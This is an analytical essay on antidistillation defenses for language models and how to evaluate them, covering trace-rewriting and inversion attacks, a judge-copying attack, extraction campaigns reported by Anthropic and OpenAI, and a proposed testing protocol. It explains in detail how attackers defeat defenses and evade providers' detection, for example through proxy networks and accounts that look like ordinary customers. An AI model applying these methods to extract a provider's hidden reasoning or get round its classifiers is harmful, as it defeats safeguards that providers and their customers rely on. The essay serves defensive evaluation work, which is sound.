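*Antidistillation is Cheap* tested rewriting with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters. The attacker doesn't know which styles the provider uses, and tells the model to preserve every fact, calculation and final answer, remove irrelevant text, use a plain and consistent tone, and keep the steps in their original order.

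This attack largely defeated the defense, as the rewritten traces were easy to distill on both GSM8K and MATH. The jargon, digressions and wrong attempts had been among the most damaging styles, but after rewriting they became particularly good training data. *Antidistillation is Cheap* attributes this to their length, which gave the rewriting model more material than the shorter, less detailed informal notes did.

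The designers of the defense acknowledge that an attacker with a capable rewriting model can substantially undermine it. This is more persuasive than a report that an attack failed, because they had no incentive to exaggerate the attack's success. An attacker could also strengthen the attack by describing the four style instructions, which are public, to the rewriting model and showing it examples of each.

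Rewriting also takes little compute at this scale. The team ran its experiments on a single GPU, and the 12-billion-parameter teacher generated 7,473 GSM8K replies in a little over two hours. Rewriting them with a model of similar size would probably take a few more hours. *Antidistillation is Cheap* argues that the defense makes cleaning the data more work for the attacker, but a few hours on one GPU would not deter a company that trains language models.

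An attacker might try to avoid the cleaning by asking the teacher for plain language. *Antidistillation is Cheap* shows that this request removed the jargon when the provider had used an ordinary instruction to produce it, but the reply stayed full of jargon when the provider had changed the teacher's internal activations instead. The paper compares only sample replies, so it doesn't show how often the request fails or how it affects a student.

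### How much the cleaning model contributes

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is larger than the Gemma 3 12B teacher whose traces it rewrote, and it can probably solve most GSM8K problems without help. The student's improvement might therefore come from Qwen's knowledge instead of the teacher's. The instruction not to recompute anything reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the provider's rewriting model corrected many of the teacher's mistakes, even though its task was to make the traces less useful to a student.

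Training two more students would help to settle the question. One should train on solutions that the cleaning model writes without seeing any teacher output, and the other on undefended traces that the same model has cleaned. All students should have the same prompts, base model and training settings. The table gives invented scores for two cases in which cleaning appears equally successful.

| Training data | Capable cleaner | Weak cleaner |
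|---|---|---|
| None (undistilled baseline) | 40% | 40% |
| Defended traces | 50% | 50% |
| Defended traces after cleaning | 68% | 68% |
| Undefended traces | 70% | 70% |
| Undefended traces after cleaning | 72% | 72% |
| Cleaner's own solutions | 67% | 52% |

Calculated in the usual way, the retained gain after cleaning is $(68-40)/(70-40)=0.93$ in both cases. But the attacker already has the cleaning model, so the student trained on its solutions is a better baseline. The share of the teacher's additional value that survives the defense is then

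$$\frac{S_{\text{defended, cleaned}}-S_{\text{cleaner alone}}}{S_{\text{undefended, cleaned}}-S_{\text{cleaner alone}}}$$

This is 0.20 with the capable cleaner and 0.80 with the weak one. The attacker gained only one point from the defended teacher when using the capable cleaner, so it could have skipped the API. The gain with the weak cleaner was 16 points, which is strong evidence that the defended traces still contained useful material.

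The comparison with cleaned undefended traces matters because cleaning may improve any training data. *Antidistillation is Cheap* cites a study by Lippmann and Yang, who found that traces in a uniform style could teach a student better than more complex traces from a stronger model. If a cleaner makes every trace more uniform, part of the student's gain could come from that uniformity rather than from undoing the defense.

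*Antidistillation is Cheap* reports neither comparison. It shows that an attacker who has a 14-billion-parameter model can train a good student despite the defense, but without those comparisons we can't tell how much the teacher contributed. The teacher's contribution was also unclear in evaluations of the nasty teacher, because those students also learned from true labels.

An evaluator could reduce the doubt by using a cleaner much weaker than the teacher, as Libon and colleagues did when they had the student rewrite its own traces. The evaluator could also train the student only on problems that the cleaner fails to solve in, say, 16 attempts. This would be closer to a real attack, because a company has most reason to copy a teacher that can do things its own models can't. A cleaner may be much less effective on such problems, since it has to recognize which steps are relevant before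 it can remove the rest.

### Rebuilding a trace from a summary

If a provider returns only an answer and a short summary, the attacker has no full trace to clean. Allouah and colleagues describe trace inversion, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov introduced in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026). The attacker trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the answer and summary, then fine-tunes a student on the reconstructed traces.

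An attacker could train the reconstruction model on an open model whose full traces $r$ are visible. For each question $x$, the attacker collects the answer $a$, writes a summary $s$ of the trace, and trains the reconstruction model $q$ to maximize

$$\sum \log q(r\mid x,s,a)$$

The attacker then gives $q$ the questions, summaries and answers from the target API. The student never trains on the provider's own text, so changes to that text meant to harm a student directly may have no effect. The defense would have to cause errors in the reconstruction model's output or leave out information required for the reconstruction.

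A reconstructed trace can be a useful solution without matching the teacher's original reasoning, and the reconstruction model may supply much of that solution itself. The cleaning-model problem is therefore more serious for reconstruction. An evaluator should compare the student with two others trained on traces from the same model, one set written from the question alone and the other from the question and answer without the summary. The differences between the students' results would show how much the answer and the summary each contribute.

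Allouah and colleagues say that reweighting serves the same goal as trace inversion and is far simpler. That is reasonable when the provider releases traces of uneven quality. But reweighting can't add steps to a summary, so it can't replace inversion when the provider hides the reasoning.

Summaries may still be useful training data even without reconstruction. Allouah and colleagues trained passive students on summaries from commercial models and report that the students recovered "nontrivial capability". Part of this improvement can come from learning the answer format. Comparing these students with others trained on answers alone would show how much the summaries added.

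### Copying a model that gives scores

Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics problems. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attacks a different kind of teacher, a language model that judges other models' answers. Developers use such judges to compare models and provide rewards during training. The attacker here wants fidelity, meaning a student that gives the same judgments as the teacher.

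The attacker asks the judge to score three answers to the same question from 1 to 10, then uses the scores to compare each pair and rank all three without more calls. The student first learns the scores and then trains on the scores, comparisons and rankings. The training labels also give some probability to neighboring scores, because 7 is a better guess than 2 when the right score is 8.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack against a defense modeled on DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer. The table shows how often the student gave exactly the same judgment as the original.

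| Student and judgment | No defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, score | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, better of two | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ranking of three | 53.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, score | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, better of two | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ranking of three | 42.6% | 41.1% |

The defense had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence about whether DOGe protects reasoning traces. The attacker trains mainly on a single number, in effect a hard label, so a defense that leaves the number unchanged can't affect this training. Sun and colleagues also trained students on a judge's written reasoning, which would give a defense more text to alter, but they didn't test the defense in that setting.

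The attack's designers also set up the defense, and they had less incentive to tune it well than the defense's inventors did. They did not test an ordinary student against it, so we can't tell from the result whether their attack overcame the defense or the defense never worked on this task.

The student's size mattered far more. In a separate test without a defense, increasing the student from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters raised exact agreement on scores from 30.0% to 49.8%. An evaluation that used only the smallest student would have greatly underestimated how much the attacker could copy.

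### Mixed data and reinforcement learning

Style steering had little effect when it altered half of the traces or fewer, which suggests that clean data can dilute the damage, but the experiment leaves another explanation open. It replaced defended traces with clean ones, keeping the total constant, and trained no student on the clean half alone. About 3,700 clean GSM8K replies may teach a student nearly as much as all 7,473. If so, the defended half did the student no harm, but mixing it with clean traces did not help the attacker extract anything from it.

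A real attacker would probably keep all the defended traces and add public solutions or traces from another teacher. *Antidistillation is Cheap* did not test this, and neither did Ma and colleagues, who explicitly assume that the attacker copies a single source. The right baseline for such a test is a student trained on the added data alone.

Reinforcement learning could undo damage that cleaning leaves behind. If a program gives each solution $y$ a reward $R(y)$ of 1 when its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, a basic method changes the student's parameters in the direction

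$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The student generates the solutions itself, so the teacher's text affects this stage only through the student's starting parameters. If the student learned bad patterns from defended traces, this stage can remove the ones that lead to wrong answers. But if the student never finds a correct answer, every reward is zero and it learns nothing.

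The adaptive tests by Ma and colleagues, Allouah and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and *Antidistillation is Cheap* stop before this stage. Javaheri and colleagues included it, and distillation still helped their students. But methods that use rewards are not always better. In a test without a defense, Sun and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRD, which treats the teacher's responses as implicit rewards. The student matched GPT-5.4's scores exactly in 25.0% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning, but in only 14.7% after LoRD.

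A good test of reinforcement learning needs three students with the same base model and the same amount of reinforcement learning. One should start from the base model, one after distillation on undefended traces, and one after distillation on defended traces. If the student distilled on defended traces ends up no better than the one that skipped distillation, the defense worked, even though both may score well. If it matches the student distilled on undefended traces, and that student is clearly better than the one that skipped distillation, the defended traces gave the attacker as much lasting benefit as the originals.

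## What AI companies report about their deployed defenses

Researchers ran nearly all of these tests on small open models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on the defenses of their own commercial models. These defenses mostly hide the model's reasoning and block attempts to extract it, whereas antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting release a damaged trace. Most of the figures therefore show how much hidden reasoning attackers still obtain, which is only indirect evidence of how much a student model could learn.

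### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

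Anthropic later reported much larger figures. In its September threat report, it named seven companies and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic also said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. If Moonshot kept the replies as training data, it got many realistic prompts without having to write them, so a shortage of good prompts may limit such a company less than it limits an academic attacker.

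In July, OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days, or about four each. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba sent up to 850 requests per account per day. A per-account request cap might have slowed that campaign but would hardly have affected the one against OpenAI.

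The companies made these attributions themselves. Anthropic says it based its own on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and reports from industry partners. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the 16 million interactions as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". OpenAI linked a core part of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson notes that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence for this. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* in Tom's Hardware.

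Outside researchers found that, for certain prompts, Kimi K3's outputs closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude and GPT models. But they said their work "cannot causally establish distillation", as quoted in *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* (The Indian Express).

### Anthropic's count of extracted tokens

On October 12, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and responds to persistent abuse with bans, usage caps or charges for blocked queries. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below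 0.1%.

A provider can directly count only the extraction it detects. Suppose that distillers used to take 100 billion reasoning tokens a month and the provider detected all of it. After a new defense, they take 1 billion tokens in ways the provider recognizes and 9 billion through accounts that look like ordinary customers. The provider would report a hundredfold reduction, although the real one is tenfold. If $D$ is detected extraction and $U$ is undetected extraction, the two ratios are

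$$\frac{D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{after}}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{D_{\text{before}}+U_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{after}}+U_{\text{after}}}$$

The reported ratio can also be too low. A restriction that applies to every account may stop extraction that the provider never noticed.

Distillers can avoid being counted in several ways. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Foreign companies have also bought conversation logs from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In that case, the provider sees only honest use because the customer sells the replies afterwards.

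Even an accurate token count doesn't show how capable the student model is. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and how much compute is available for training. Better training methods can also make up for missing data, as MixMatch did for Jagielski and colleagues.

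A hundredfold reduction may also leave a large attacker with plenty of data, so the amount still extracted matters as well as the percentage removed. One percent of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distill its own reasoning model. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek selected its samples and Anthropic's reduction applies to reasoning tokens, not exchanges.

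The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of a defense, because it rises both when detection improves and when attackers open more accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, but it says that a new account replaces each banned one. The speed of a ban is more informative, because it limits how much each account can collect. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation begins.

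The false-positive rate measures harm to honest customers, not how many attacks get through. Even when the rate is low, most blocked requests can be honest. Suppose an API receives 10 million requests, and its classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest requests. If 1% of all requests are attacks, the classifier blocks 90,000 attacks and 9,900 honest requests. If only one request in 10,000 is an attack, it blocks 900 attacks and about 10,000 honest requests. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since September 24, according to KultureGeek, so customers may pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

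The defense also affects customers in ways that the classifier's false-positive rate doesn't measure. Some customers had to change their software because of the new restrictions on editing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic warns on its help page that one temporary workaround can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for.

### OpenAI's attack success rates

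OpenAI tested its defenses with automated attackers that tried to recover reasoning the model had generated for an earlier request. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, reports an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. When the attackers targeted reasoning for the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

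OpenAI trained the newer model to refuse extraction requests, added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and tied hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. The comparison changes both the model and its safeguards, so it can't show which change helped most. OpenAI says it is adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, and testing the updated version would help separate the effects.

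The high success rates against the older model are evidence that the attackers were competent. The tests were also adaptive, because the attackers adjusted to the model's responses. But IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that the tests were black-box, so the attackers had no access to the system's internals. Someone who knew exactly how the safeguards worked might do better, as attackers did against MELON once they knew its method.

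Lowering the success rate greatly increases the number of attempts a large attack needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, an attacker needs $N/p$ attempts on average to collect $N$ traces. For 800,000 traces, that is about 1.5 million attempts at a success rate of 54.0% and 400 million at 0.2%. Those 400 million attempts are more than twice the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months.

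But an attacker would choose the easier target, so the 0.9% success rate for reasoning from the current request matters more than the 0.2% rate. At 0.9%, collecting 800,000 traces would take about 89 million attempts, which is fewer than Alibaba's reported total. OpenAI would probably ban many of the accounts before they got that far, so this attack may still be impractical.

The average can also hide a method that works reliably. OpenAI pooled the results of six attacker models. If each made the same number of attempts, an average of 0.2% could mean that one succeeded 1.2% of the time and the other five never did. The 0.2% could also mean that one attempt in 500 used a method that always works. An attacker who found that method would need only 800,000 attempts to collect 800,000 traces.

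Outside researchers found a gap that OpenAI's August fixes had left open. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that the security firm Xint recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 23. Xint didn't report training a student model on what it recovered.

### How much the hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI also measured student capability in an internal experiment. It trained two versions of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. It gave one version the teacher's exact reasoning and the other only what users normally see: final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions.

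After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKDiario reports that the student trained on exact reasoning stayed ahead only at the largest amount of compute tested, while the other did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this was inference compute, which the student uses to answer questions, but mentions only the exact-reasoning student's advantage at higher budgets.

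The argument about defenses that keep the top answer applies here too. Let $S_{\text{exact}}$ and $S_{\text{visible}}$ be the two students' scores. An attacker who has the exact reasoning also has the visible material and can train on whichever works better. Compared with an attacker who has both, hiding the reasoning perfectly therefore removes

$$\max(S_{\text{exact}},\,S_{\text{visible}})-S_{\text{visible}}$$

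At the smaller inference budgets, this difference was zero after reinforcement learning, so for these two ways of training, an attacker would have done equally well with only the visible material. Training on both exact reasoning and summaries might still have worked better than training on either alone.

This may be because the student trained on exact reasoning learned to write long solutions, which a small budget cuts short. If so, the attacker could shorten the traces before training, and the hidden reasoning might then help at smaller budgets too.

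OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The experiment supports this for attackers who stop after fine-tuning and for those who can afford the largest inference budget. A well-funded attacker might well pay for that budget, so protecting hidden reasoning can still be worthwhile despite the reversal at smaller budgets. But the reversal shows that a test that stops after fine-tuning can overstate the protection, as Javaheri and colleagues also argue.

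The experiment uses the visible material as its baseline, so it measures how much the hidden reasoning adds but not how much a student learns from ordinary replies. Measuring that would require a third student with the same training but no teacher outputs. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, points out that anyone with access to a model's outputs, including legitimate customers, can turn them into training data. An attacker could also try trace inversion on the summaries.

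Providers could also alter the visible replies. The September advisory from US security agencies suggests giving suspected distillers correct information through varied reasoning paths or in inconsistent styles, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This resembles style steering, which an attacker with a capable rewriting model largely defeated. The extraction rates from Anthropic and OpenAI concern hidden reasoning, so they provide no evidence about such changes.

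RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change companies' incentives to copy models, even if those measures materially raise costs or substantially reduce the quality of the copies.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic and OpenAI both measured their own defenses. KultureGeek notes that Anthropic's results are not an independent audit, although internal and external teams tested its filters and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. Such testing improves a defense, but it doesn't independently estimate how much reasoning attackers can still extract.

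OpenAI's averages are hard to interpret without the attackers' budgets. A 0.2% success rate is much stronger evidence for the defense if each attacker had weeks and thousands of accounts than if each had a few short conversations. Outsiders also need the success rates of the best attacker and the best single method, as well as a repeat of the test by an independent team. For the July campaign, Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI didn't disclose how many extraction attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many users had links to Moonshot.

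OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information about that campaign "for security reasons". Security is a good reason to keep attack prompts and detection signals private. OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability, so a detailed description could have helped attackers elsewhere. Distillers who knew the detection signals could also avoid them. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts in a test or the best attacker's success rate, because nobody could learn how to carry out the attack from either number.

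## What an evaluation should report

A success rate or the accuracy of a student trained on defended outputs is hard to interpret without knowing the attackers' budget. Libon and colleagues therefore propose that reports on output-level defenses should, at a minimum, state an explicit threat model. They also want papers that introduce a defense to use realistic budgets and report results under several threat models. They want providers to test again whenever the API changes. Libon and colleagues argue that a defense the provider wrongly trusts can be worse than none, because it may stop people from looking for a better one.

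Allouah and colleagues want evaluators to judge a defense jointly on how much an adaptive student learns, how much generation costs, and how good the traces are. They say no defense currently dominates by that standard. Their proposal complements the one from Libon and colleagues, which specifies the attacker in detail but says less about customers. Allouah and colleagues measure what customers lose but hold the attacker's prompts and interface fixed.

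### A checklist from adversarial examples

The most detailed list comes from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. They included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations it would have exposed. The table adapts the items that also apply to distillation.

| Advice for adversarial examples | Equivalent for distillation |
|---|---|
| State a precise threat model | State the budgets, the interface, and what the attacker knows and already has |
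| Adapt the attack to the full defense | Adapt the queries, data processing and training to the defense |
| Report accuracy when nobody is attacking | Report what ordinary customers lose |
| If the defense rejects some inputs, plot detections against false alarms | If the defense alters only suspicious accounts' replies, plot the share of attack traffic altered against the share of honest traffic altered |
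| Check that a larger allowed change never makes the attack weaker | Check that extra queries or knowledge never make the best student worse |
| Double the number of attack steps | Double the training time and the number of settings tried |
| Average over a defense's randomness | Repeat prompts, then combine the replies or choose among them |
| Use attacks of different kinds, including a hard-label attack | Include cleaning, reweighting, rewriting and training on answers alone |
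| Attack a similar model that has no defense | Run the same recipe on undefended outputs |
| Try new attacks on defenses known to be broken | Try new recipes on outputs from antidistillation sampling |

Carlini and colleagues also tell researchers to compare a new defense's results with those of older defenses under the strongest known attack. A comparison with antidistillation sampling should therefore use its results against the weighted student instead of the passive one.

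In image classification, Carlini and colleagues count a model as failing on an image if any attack fools it. This rule applies only partly to distillation. A distiller has to train one student on the whole dataset, so an evaluator can't combine the successes of several students in this way. But the attacker can choose the best version of each trace, whether cleaned, rewritten or collected again, and train a single student on the mixture.

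Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows why. Its appendix answers the list item by item, but the full answer on clean accuracy is "We reported." The answer on the threat model mostly lists things the defense lacks, such as a detector, and doesn't give the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

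### A combined protocol

The following protocol combines these proposals with lessons from the retests of language-model defenses. None of the papers proposes all of it.

1. State a claim that an experiment could refute. Athalye and colleagues give a model claim for image classifiers, which specifies the accuracy, the largest change to the picture and the attacker's access. *Antidistillation is Cheap* describes its defense as a low-cost deterrent that raises the attacker's costs. That is too vague to test until someone says by how much.

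2. Report the undistilled baseline and the scores after training on undefended outputs, defended outputs and answers alone. When Allouah and colleagues trained a student on MATH traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, its accuracy rose from 1.0% to 12.1%, but questions and answers alone took it to 11.3%. Even a perfect defense of those traces would have removed less than one point. On GSM8K, the traces took the student to 51.8% and answers alone to only 3.4%, so there was much more to protect.

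3. Use student recipes unlike the proxy. At least one student should come from another model family, and at least one should be much larger than the proxy. If a capable model rewrites the traces, add a student trained on that model's own solutions.

4. Put as much tuning effort into the attack as into the defense, and report both. Designers who try 50 versions of a defense against one fixed student may simply find the version that suits that student. After the designers settle on a final version, someone should attack it afresh. Athalye and colleagues compare this last attack to scoring a model on test data. If the designers then change the defense, they need another attack.

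5. Plot student accuracy at several query budgets and several defense strengths.

6. Train with several random seeds and give intervals, including for the differences between students.

7. Report the strongest attack. Zhao and colleagues list "defense success rate" among the common measures, meaning the share of attacks that stay below a chosen accuracy or fidelity. If one of two attacks succeeds, the rate is 50%. Adding eight weak attacks raises it to 90%, although a real attacker would still use the one that works. Evaluators should pick the best recipe on one set of problems and score it on another. Otherwise, the best of ten equally good students could look about 2.4 points too strong on a 1,000-problem test through luck alone.

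8. Report accuracy, speed and readability for customers at the same settings that produced the protection figures.

9. Release the code, the defended and undefended outputs, and a record of the attacks that failed. Allouah and colleagues discovered the two-word traces in the trace-rewriting data because Ma and colleagues had published it. In that data, 71.7% of the rewrites had five words or fewer, which the accuracy figures gave no hint of. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that many adaptive attacks are weak partly because earlier papers showed only the attack that worked, without explaining how anyone found it.

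### The protocol applied to an invented defense

Suppose a company rewrites parts of its math model's traces with a defense called Haze. The company claims that Haze keeps retained gain on word problems at or below 0.25 and lowers the teacher's accuracy by no more than two points. The claim covers an attacker who has 5,000 prompts, 10,000 calls and the reference answers, and who knows everything about Haze except a secret key. The API returns text and doesn't allow prefilling.

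The numbers below are invented. Each row adds a test and shows the best student found so far. The student starts at 40%, except in the last row, where a stronger one starts at 50%. Retained gain compares the best recipe on defended outputs with the best on undefended ones.

| Test added | Best with Haze | Best without Haze | Retained gain | The company's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive student, 5,000 calls | 43% | 70% | 0.10 | Holds so far |
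| Answers only | 46% | 70% | 0.20 | Holds so far |
| Cleaned traces, five seeds | 47% | 70% | 0.23 | Uncertain |
| Weighted traces, with as much tuning as Haze | 52% | 71% | 0.39 | Refuted |
| Two calls per prompt | 55% | 72% | 0.47 | Refuted |
| Larger student from another family | 64% | 76% | 0.54 | Refuted |

An evaluation that tested only the passive student would have found that Haze removes 90% of the benefit of distillation. The student trained on cleaned traces also scores below the limit, but its standard error is 0.9 points over five seeds, which gives a 95% interval of 44.5% to 49.5%. That corresponds to a retained gain of 0.15 to 0.32, a range that includes the limit even without the uncertainty in the other scores. With the same standard error, the weighted student's interval for retained gain is 0.31 to 0.47, entirely above the limit.

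Haze could still be useful. Suppose it lowers the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 88.5%, as promised, but makes generation take 1.8 times as long. If the company instead returned only answers, a student that starts at 40% accuracy would reach only 46%, a retained gain of about 0.2, and the teacher would not slow down. Haze is therefore worth considering only for customers who need to read the teacher's reasoning, and the company should have people check whether the traces are still readable.

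The company might instead have claimed that Haze makes copying at least five times as expensive. If a student needs 1,500 undefended replies to reach 55%, then 10,000 calls is almost seven times as many, and the claim is true. But this precise, true claim would not matter to the provider, because at one cent per call the attacker's bill rises only from \$15 to \$100, which is too little to deter an attacker.

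### When to stop attacking

If the weighted student had failed too, the evaluator could have kept trying other recipes, but no number of failures would prove that the defense works. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. According to Nasr and colleagues, an empirical test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

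Ordinary statistics don't help much, because an attacker doesn't draw recipes at random and needs only one that works. If 20 recipes drawn at random from a large collection all fail, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of the collection would work, but an attacker could still find one that does.

Failed attacks are still evidence, and how much they count depends on the attackers' skill. Suppose there is an even chance that a defense has a weakness, and a team would find such a weakness 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of a weakness to

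$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1}\approx 17\%$$

If a defense starts with a 50% chance of having a weakness, and a team that would find a weakness 20% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to 44%. If the chance starts at 90%, which may be closer to the record in neighboring fields, it is still 64% after a strong team, one that would find a weakness 80% of the time, finds nothing. A second strong team's failure would lower it to about 26%, but only if the teams don't share the same blind spots. These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure a team's skill this precisely, but testing the team on a defense with a known weakness gives some idea of it.

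An evaluator can set the attack effort in advance, double it once, and stop if the best student model barely improves. A plateau can be misleading, as it was in the averaging attack on ADAGE, so evaluators should also try a different kind of attack before they stop. They should publish the stopping rule with the result.

### Who should run the attacks

A defense's designers should attack it first, because they know it best and can still fix what they find. But it's hard to try wholeheartedly to break your own work. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks very often fail because the person running them made a correctable mistake, and a designer who wants the defense to work has little reason to look for that mistake. Tramèr and colleagues later found attacks that designers had missed in their own adaptive tests.

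Independent teams have found most of the weaknesses in antidistillation sampling, but independent re-evaluations are scarce. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating defenses for every ten proposing them. In the study of the ICLR 2018 defenses by Athalye and colleagues, rebuilding defenses from their descriptions took five times as long as testing their security. Evaluators would have much more time for attacks if code and models were published.

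Outsiders make mistakes too, and they may want the defense to fail. This is a particular worry when they build their own version of the defense, as Sun and colleagues did with DOGe. Tramèr and colleagues handled this problem well by contacting the designers before submitting their paper and offering them code or adversarial examples to check.

An open challenge brings in ideas that neither team would have had. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected subset of their tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. But that competition was about prompt injection, where participants can try an idea and quickly see the result. A distillation challenge would need to give participants API access with a fixed query budget, because a fixed set of saved traces would rule out attacks that choose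 or repeat queries. It would also need hidden test problems and a limit on submissions, or participants could tune their student models to the test.

Prizes can attract skilled people, but an unclaimed prize may only mean that it was too small. If a serious attempt costs \$3,000 in computing and takes a month of work, hardly anyone will try for a \$5,000 prize. The organizers should report how many teams made serious attempts and what they tried.

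Of these methods, only a proof covers attacks nobody has thought of. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that those for image classifiers usually cover only a specific set of pictures. Proofs about distillation also cover less than the provider needs. For example, Allouah and colleagues' proof of the best way to weight traces doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites them.

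I would trust a defense most if its designers had published a serious attempt to break it and at least two outside teams had then tried different methods and failed to break it.

### Objections

The most practical objection is the cost of training so many students. Six recipes, four query budgets, three defense strengths and five seeds make 360 runs on defended outputs, plus 120 on undefended ones, which an academic group may not be able to afford. It could instead try all six recipes once on both kinds of output (12 runs), train the best two at every budget, on undefended outputs and at each defense strength (32 runs), and repeat the winner with five seeds on both kinds of output (10 runs). That reduces the total from 480 runs to 54, but it could miss a recipe that does badly in a single early run and would have won with more queries. A group that can't afford even 54 runs can make a narrower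 claim.

Some people worry that publishing attacks and defended outputs will help distillers. Libon and colleagues reply that their attacks use only techniques other researchers had already documented. Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping such results private would be more dangerous, because people would go on deploying defenses that only appear to work. Both replies are convincing for research defenses. Anyone with the code can generate traces from an open teacher on a public benchmark, so releasing them gives a distiller almost nothing.

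Publishing an attack is a more serious worry when the defense already protects a commercial model. Fixing the defense before publication can't protect traces that distillers have already saved, but early warning lets the provider stop releasing more traces under the broken defense. Researchers could tell the provider first, publish how much accuracy the attack recovered, and withhold the exact method for a while. The provider could also give vetted outside teams the defended outputs under a confidentiality agreement. The public would then have to trust those teams, which is still better than trusting the provider alone.

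Strict standards might also discourage early work. Many useful ideas begin as weak defenses, and a student with one GPU may never publish if reviewers demand 54 training runs and two outside teams. Tramèr and colleagues say they don't consider the techniques behind the defenses they broke worthless. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not meet all the items on their list.

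The evidence should match the claim. It is fine for a paper to show only that a new method harms a passive student. Savani and colleagues' finding that a proxy can predict what harms another student is interesting despite the later attacks. Reviewers should ask for the full protocol only when a paper claims that a defense will stop real distillers, or when a company asks customers and regulators to rely on it.
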